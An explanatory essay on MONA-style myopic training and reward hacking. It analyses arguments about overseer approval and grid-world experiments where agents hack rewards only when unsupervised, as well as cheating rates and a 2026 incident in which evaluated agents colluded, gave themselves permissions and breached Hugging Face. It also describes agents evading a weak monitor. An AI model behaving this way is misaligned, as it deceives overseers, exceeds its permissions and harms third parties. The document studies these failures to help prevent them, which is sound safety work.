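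One-step training can weaken an existing tendency, but only if the overseer gives the actions it leads to a lower score. Suppose an agent can send either of two messages, one of which would help it get unauthorised access to a server next week. If both get an approval score of 0.9, the average update favours neither, and the agent can still choose between them based on its existing goal. If the overseer finds the message that would help it get access slightly odd and gives it 0.88, training gradually makes the agent less likely to send it.

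Lindner expects preparations for a hack to usually look strange and so earn less approval. But he acknowledged to Filan that a model that already makes long-term plans against its developers could reason about its training and try to keep those plans from being trained away. It might, for example, choose only preparations that look normal.

### Selection between training runs

Developers can also bring back a long horizon without changing the reward, through the way they choose between trained models. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) helps to explain how, using the example of a recommendation system whose developers measure how accurately it predicts what users will click. The developers want it to improve by making better predictions for the users it has. But its recommendations can also change the users, and it could score better if they became easier to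 predict. In the paper, "auto-induced distributional shift" means a change in the data caused by the algorithm's own predictions or behaviour. The paper includes a content-recommendation environment in which the mix of users changes in this way.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* calls an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if it didn't exist. For example, a recommender that learns only from today's clicks may gain nothing from making users more predictable next month. But the incentive is still there, and the paper warns that changes to the learning algorithm or the training regime could reveal it.

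Choosing the best of several runs can be a change of this kind. Suppose a company trains two recommenders on same-day accuracy alone:

| Recommender | Accuracy on day 1 | Accuracy on day 30 | Average over the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which leaves users' interests as they are | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B, which happens to narrow users' interests | 68% | 80% | 74% |

Each update had a horizon of one day, so none rewarded B for changing its users. But a manager who compares monthly averages is selecting over a horizon of a month, and will keep B. If the company then makes slightly different copies of B and selects again in the same way, it will favour whichever copy changes users most effectively.

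The same thing could happen with MONA. Suppose each run has a 5 per cent chance of randomly drifting into weak tests. If a developer trains eight agents, the chance that at least one writes weak tests is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. That agent's total reward would be 1.8 and the others' would be 1.4, so a developer who keeps the agent with the highest total would choose it. With 20 runs, the chance rises to 64 per cent.

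A developer can make the same mistake when choosing settings such as the learning rate, or when deciding which saved version of a model to release. Farquhar and colleagues report choosing settings under which both methods worked, without tuning them to a specific quantity. In the coding example, the developer could select safely by comparing the programs on independent tests. Comparing average approval instead of total reward would also help, as long as the approval doesn't include the later gain from the hack.

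### The argument that short horizons add little safety

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that training on single steps would make reinforcement learning much harder without a clear benefit for safety. Filan put the central part of this argument to Lindner, using Ngo's example of an AI that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The argument has four premises:

1. To train a capable agent one step at a time, the overseer has to judge how each step will affect results that arrive much later.
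2. To make that judgement, the overseer has to imagine what the agent will do next.
3. An imagined future can mislead the overseer in the same way as a real one. The person reading the first paragraph may imagine the rest of the book, including propaganda in favour of AI, and be persuaded by it or expect it to sell well.
4. The overseer then approves the first paragraph because of where it leads, and training reinforces the first step of a manipulative plan.

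A vaguer forecast might avoid the manipulation, but it would also make the overseer less useful. For example, an overseer who can't picture a finished program can't tell which part the agent should write first. The argument is that a forecast detailed enough to train a competent agent is probably also detailed enough to mislead the overseer.

The equivalence with Q\* supports the first two premises, because training on approval that perfectly predicts the measured return produces the same behaviour as ordinary RL. Ngo's argument also implies that one-step training can produce an agent that thinks more than one step ahead.

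Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA may reduce performance and that an agent trained with it may still carry out multi-step hacks. Lindner also agreed with Filan that a manipulative policy could be optimal under one-step training. But he argued that training makes small, local changes, so it is unlikely to produce such a policy unless the model already plans far ahead.

Filan replied with a deliberately unrealistic story about an AI that makes chemicals. By accident, it makes one that would leave its overseer slightly woozy and content. The overseer imagines taking the chemical and approving of the result, so the overseer approves of it now. A slightly stronger version would earn slightly more approval, so training could reach a harmful chemical through small changes, without the AI doing any long-term planning. Lindner did not object to the logic and said the question was how likely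 such a case would be.

### Small errors in approval and in summed reward

The main reply to Ngo's argument is that a small mistake by the overseer in a summed reward can make a catastrophic strategy the best one available, while a small mistake in approval is less likely to do so. This is disputed because Ngo's argument implies that one mistake about the future can affect the approval for every step that leads there.

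For some kinds of error, the reply is clearly right. The agent in an earlier section walked in circles because a bonus of 0.02 per step could add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. If the 0.02 were instead an error in the approval for a single step, it would change the agent's choice only where the correct move was less than 0.02 better. An overseer who watched the agent circle could also lower the approval for the next step.

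A small error can still matter if it favours the same bad move everywhere. In Camera Dropbox, one wasted move changes the correct approval by only 0.01, so an error that consistently favours turning left by 0.02 could keep an agent circling indefinitely. The agent would then fail at its task, which is usually a much smaller problem than an agent succeeding by disabling its supervision.

The result for a harmful plan with several steps depends on whether the overseer's mistakes are independent. Suppose the plan needs five preparatory steps, and the overseer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly preferring each one to the honest alternative.

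| Source of the mistakes | Chance that all five steps win approval |
|---|---|
| A separate mistake at each step | 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000 |
| One false belief about where the plan leads | 0.1, or 1 in 10 |

The reply to Ngo is convincing in the first case and much less convincing in the second. The available experiments fit this. Random noise in Camera Dropbox had little effect on the horizon at which hacking began, but in the loan task, the hack returned when approval was based on a frozen model's decisions. That approval had a consistent error, because it rewarded any summary that led to the biased answer. Neither experiment tested the case Ngo describes, in which a person imagines the rest of a plan.

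Lindner and Filan worked out that an overseer's foresight would cause trouble when the overseer correctly predicts a good result but doesn't notice that it comes from something bad. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward from a hack has no reason to approve its preparation, and one who foresees both the reward and how the agent gets it will disapprove. Filan gave the example of an AI that sets up a company, where the overseer might predict large profits without realising that they will come from misconduct. The AI could also hand a task to another program, and the overseer might check that the program has the right objective but be unable to predict how the program will pursue it.

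Lindner found it hard to think of realistic cases where a person would be good at predicting the outcome but unaware of the method. He accepted that this could happen with a prediction market, and said he had no general way to design approval that avoids the problem. He also hoped people would correct a bias once somebody pointed it out, and suggested that his disagreement with critics might depend on this.

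Approval is therefore safer than summed reward if the overseer judges both how a plan works and how it ends. If the overseer bases every judgement on the same forecast of the result, training on single steps loses most of its advantage. Mistakes in that forecast will also be harder to avoid when the agent knows more than its overseer, so the method needs good oversight to work with capable agents.

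### Good plans that the overseer can't foresee

An agent trained only on approval won't learn a brilliant plan if its overseer sees no value in the early steps. Farquhar and colleagues say AlphaGo's move 37, for example, would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA because the foresight behind it surprised people.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought this example overstated the drawback of training on single steps. When Lee Sedol saw the move, he thought hard about it instead of dismissing it. Commentators found it unusual but seemed to see some of its purpose. Filan suspected a top professional of the time might have rated it highly, although a good amateur would not. He thought some of the new opening moves Go programs discovered were better examples, because people understood them only after following the play for about ten moves. Ten moves is still a small part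 of a typical game, which lasts about 200.

Lindner replied that a team of experts could debate an unusual move before scoring it. He expected MONA to miss some exceptional moves but still reach a significantly superhuman level, because people can recognise a good move more easily than they can invent one. He could often recognise a research proposal as excellent, for example, even though he wouldn't have thought of it himself. This is a reason for optimism, but it doesn't measure how far MONA could surpass its human evaluators. Filan proposed testing this directly by training a Go program with a strong amateur's evaluations as approval and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur.

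Go is also the least favourable case for MONA, because the rules define winning exactly. In the test-writing experiment, where the reward was inaccurate, MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. A developer who looked only at the training reward would have wrongly concluded that MONA made the programs worse.

Whether an agent should learn strategies that nobody foresees depends on how often they are good and how much harm the bad ones do. Suppose a good strategy does 10 units of good. If a bad one does 10 units of harm, learning such strategies is beneficial on average when more than half are good. If a bad one does 990 units of harm, more than 99 per cent have to be good. Farquhar and colleagues similarly describe the choice as a balance between the possible benefits and harms of novel strategies, given how likely an agent is to learn each kind.

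### When MONA is worth its cost

Because of this trade-off, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025. They thought those agents were too weak, and the stakes of their uses too low, to justify giving up good strategies. They also expected that developers could detect reward hacking and correct the reward before the hacking caused catastrophic harm.

Correcting the reward after a problem appears, called patching, works only if somebody notices that the behaviour is bad, finds a change that stops it without ruining the agent, and can replace the agent with the corrected version. This must happen before the agent does serious damage. These conditions are reasonable for a chatbot under test, but harder to meet for an agent that runs a critical service, or for one that can copy itself or resist replacement.

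The researchers would improve monitoring first, but they warn against using a weak monitor as a training signal. They imagine an agent that learns to make money with a computer and discovers that it can send phishing emails carrying ransomware. A simple scanner of outgoing code would probably catch the ransomware. But if developers subtracted reward whenever the scanner flagged something, ordinary RL might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. MONA would give the agent no reason to compress the code, because that wouldn't make the action look more useful to the overseer. The researchers compare the effect of ordinary RL here to antibiotic resistance, since training against a weak monitor favours the behaviour that the monitor can't detect.

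They therefore made an exception to their advice. Even for systems weaker than the ones that worry them most, a developer may need MONA if it can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures in some safety property and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They also advised against using ordinary RL over the whole task when training with a monitor-like reward, unless the developer is willing to accept hidden reasoning.

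In his later interview with Filan, Lindner was somewhat more optimistic about near-term use. He thought MONA could plausibly improve real performance with the development methods of the time, because the measured reward is often inaccurate, but he had no realistic experiment to support this. The original advice also depended on weak agents, low stakes and detectable hacks, so a developer would have to recheck those conditions for each more capable system.

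## Harmful early steps in language-model agents trained on whole tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Summed reward is a plausible cause, since many developers train agents on a score for the whole task. But agents can take harmful steps for other reasons, and a description of an agent's behaviour doesn't show the cause.

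### Three tests for blaming summed reward

To attribute a harmful early step to summed reward, a researcher needs to establish three things:

- harm: the designer would have rejected the step if they had understood it;
- payoff: the step earned little or nothing itself, and the rewards after it would have been lower without it;
- removal: the agent stops taking the step when the developer leaves later rewards out of its update.

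The payoff test excludes single-step hacks and incidental steps. To apply it, a researcher has to start from the same point and compare outcomes with and without the step.

The removal test compares agents trained with and without later rewards counting toward each step, to check for causes outside the reward. If a habit from pretraining or an instruction in the prompt produces the harmful step, both agents should take it about as often. The comparison is fair only if both are trained with the same step scores. The agent trained without later rewards must also still be able to do its task, because an agent that has learned nothing will not hack the reward either.

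MONA's two language-model experiments pass all three tests, but each task had only two steps, while by 2026 agents sometimes worked on a single task for days.

### Language-model agents in grid worlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied tasks of up to 50 moves. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small environments from 2017, into text. In five of these environments, the observed reward, which the agent receives, differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designer wants.

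In an environment called Absent Supervisor, the shortest route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. Crossing it always lowers the hidden reward, but it lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. Çağatan and Zhao first tested four existing models without further training, showing them the grid and the available moves but not the goal. All four earned more observed reward than hidden reward. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged 28.09 observed and 13.39 hidden.

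The hidden reward can also make an agent look safer than it is. In a task about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a hidden reward of 41.27, close to the maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it walked into the shutdown tile because it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward alone, using GRPO with four attempts per group. Before training, all four models scored between about −63 and −23 on both rewards in the two environments below, and the large gap between the two rewards had not yet appeared.

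| Environment | Model size | Observed reward after training | Hidden reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion, two of three runs | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion, training unfinished | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race | 7 and 14 billion | about 22 | about 0 |

Absent Supervisor passes the harm test if we accept the hidden penalty as a stand-in for harm. It also passes the payoff test, because stepping onto the tile gives no reward by itself but lets the agent reach the goal in fewer moves, and each move lowers the reward by 1. Çağatan and Zhao did not run the removal test.

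Çağatan and Zhao tried GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state. The results were the same in Absent Supervisor and in a second environment. They conclude that credit assignment isn't the main problem. They think the agent settles on the shortcut before it finds the safe route, so a more precise method has no safe behaviour to reinforce.

Their results suggest another explanation for the largest model. They estimate the maximum observed reward at about 40, which the 14-billion-parameter agent roughly reached. To do so, it must usually have taken the longer, safe route when the supervisor was present, avoiding the penalty. So it had probably found that route and learned to use it only under supervision. More exploration would not correct this, because the shortcut earns more observed reward when the supervisor is absent. GiGPO wouldn't correct it either, since it still counts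 the later rewards that make the shortcut score higher.

Boat Race is weaker evidence about harm because the trained agents' behavior was useless but did no damage. The agent is supposed to drive laps around a track, and it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained agents instead moved back and forth over one arrow. Driving laps would have earned them little more observed reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without any training on the task, earned an observed reward of 24.07, compared with about 22 for the trained agents. Its hidden reward was 48.42, compared with near zero for the trained agents.

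Çağatan and Zhao also tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves, and a bonus for less predictable output. The prompts delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it, and the longer record made no difference. A small bonus had no effect on the exploits, and a larger one made the output incoherent. None of these changes removed later rewards from the update, so the results don't show what would happen without those rewards.

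### How often agents cheat

Researchers can measure cheating by frontier models on much longer tasks, but they usually lack access to the models' training. According to an online summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

This figure is evidence of harm, in the sense of behaviour the designers would reject. It doesn't show that cheating makes success more likely, because it covers only successful runs. Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks, succeeds on 100, and cheats in 16 of those successes. If it also cheats in 16 of the failures, it succeeds half the time whether or not it cheats. If it cheats in only 4 of the failures, it succeeds in 80 per cent of the runs with cheating and 47 per cent of the runs without.

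Even the second pattern could be misleading if agents cheat more on some tasks than on others. An agent that cheats mainly on hard tasks may fail often when it cheats, even though it would have failed more often without cheating. Researchers would have to compare attempts at the same task with and without cheating. Even if cheating helped during testing, that would not show what training had rewarded.

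An agent may also have learned to cheat while training on quite different tasks. In 2025, Anthropic published a paper on emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production reinforcement learning. "Emergent misalignment" means that training on one kind of bad behaviour leads to others that nobody trained. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, followed it up outside production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026).

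If hacking spreads in this way, researchers need to look for the reward behind it in the training tasks as well as in the task where they notice the harm. Suppose a model learns to hack in a single step by hard-coding test answers, and this makes it more willing to break rules elsewhere. It might then take a harmful first step in a long task even though no later reward had reinforced that step. Crediting each step only with its own score would not necessarily prevent this, because the original hack earned its reward immediately.

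### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating took unauthorised actions against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the agents' cybersecurity skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym and had turned off some of its usual safeguards. The agents accessed some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

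Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, so the harm test is easy to apply.

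Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's own summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives more weight to the search for solutions, though it also describes agents reasoning about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on site, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts. They warn that those agents made mistakes, which limits the evidence on motives.

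The attack did not raise the agents' scores. Many agents already had an answer that the scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. If OpenAI had trained on these attempts, the attack would have been an incidental step for those agents, because they could have earned the same reward by submitting the answer earlier. Summed reward could have contributed to the attack only through earlier training in which similar behaviour increased the reward.

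METR and OpenAI had agreed that the independent investigation would not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also removed some information about the main model's training from the published version. OpenAI's own investigation did cover training, and the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes two cases that fit the harm and payoff tests well.

In one case, the task was to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained unauthorised access to the original and copied it into its submission. OpenAI reports that this earned a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

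In the other, the agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself permissions it was not meant to have, changed the time and earned a positive reward. This is unusually clear evidence that taking those permissions helped the agent earn the reward, because it could not have completed the task with the tools it was meant to use.

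A broken task like this can produce a strong training signal under GRPO, a common training method, because GRPO gives rare successes a large advantage. If only the attempt that breaks the rules succeeds, the tokens that gained the extra permissions receive that advantage too. OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used, so its training may not have worked this way.

OpenAI also found that agents probed their environment in unauthorised ways more often as one training run progressed. That run contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant over the same period, but its more serious forms increased sharply. OpenAI concludes only that reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's behaviour in the evaluation.

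OpenAI therefore links the behaviour to positive reward in training. In its account of the causes, it doesn't explain how that reward was divided among the steps, or compare whole-task reward with a version that leaves out later rewards. Wijk and colleagues did not examine training in their investigation, so they don't link the behaviour to reward assignment.

This gap also affects OpenAI's planned remedy, which is to use more reward models that identify and discourage unsafe behaviour during training. OpenAI doesn't say whether it will use their scores to reject unsafe attempts or add them to the task reward. If it adds them, a later success could outweigh the penalty for an unsafe first step. Deciding which steps to penalise would also be difficult because, as OpenAI notes, an unexpected shortcut can be exactly what a user wants.

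### What else could explain the behaviour

Some hacks that look long may take only one step, such as running a script that finds a hidden answer and submits it. An agent trained only on immediate rewards could learn these too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers hacks of any length. Checking only the final answer, and not how the agent reached it, encourages guessing, invented reasoning and misuse of tools. On this account, the main fault is that the score leaves out something important, and summing rewards can make that fault worse.

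Agents may have learned other harmful steps in the incident from training in which those steps were useful. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An agent trained to maximise its own return would have no reason to do this unless it expected something back. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began because it had trained models to work together using an official collaboration tool, and the habit carried over to situations without the tool. But agents did not always put the group first. One abandoned an experiment because it estimated the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20 per cent and the chance of a benefit at less than 5 per cent.

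Habits from pretraining are harder to rule out. In Çağatan and Zhao's study, the gap between observed and hidden reward appeared during reinforcement learning, so it did not simply carry over from the Qwen2.5 models' pretraining. The tests of existing models can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning, because companies had already trained those models in ways that outsiders can't examine. In OpenAI's case, the increase during training suggests that pretraining is not the whole explanation. But training could also lead a model to probe its environment more often by making it more capable or more persistent in general. Impossible tasks gave persistent agents a reason to keep looking for another way. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised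 message board.

The original prompt did not ask for the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that it told agents to use only the intended method and warned that they would fail if they used any other, but messages from other agents may have acted as further instructions. In a later test, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's production system prompt and surrounding software. This is a good reason to use better prompts, but it doesn't show where the tendency came from, because a prompt can suppress behaviour that training has reinforced.

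Prompts also explain part of the grid-world results. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Instruct earned a hidden reward of −9.06 when the prompt gave no goal and 21.96 when the prompt told it to complete laps. The higher score is still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned without being told the goal.

A company with saved training attempts could test many of these explanations by restoring the environment to the moment before an unauthorised step, continuing several times with the step and several times without it, and comparing the rewards. This would measure the step's payoff without retraining the model. The removal test would require new training runs and a score for every step. With 16 problems, 64 attempts at each and 64 turns per attempt, which is realistic for software agents, a single update would need 65,536 scores. Starting with Çağatan and Zhao's grid worlds would take far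 fewer resources. Their code is public, and a researcher could calculate approval for each move from the hidden reward.
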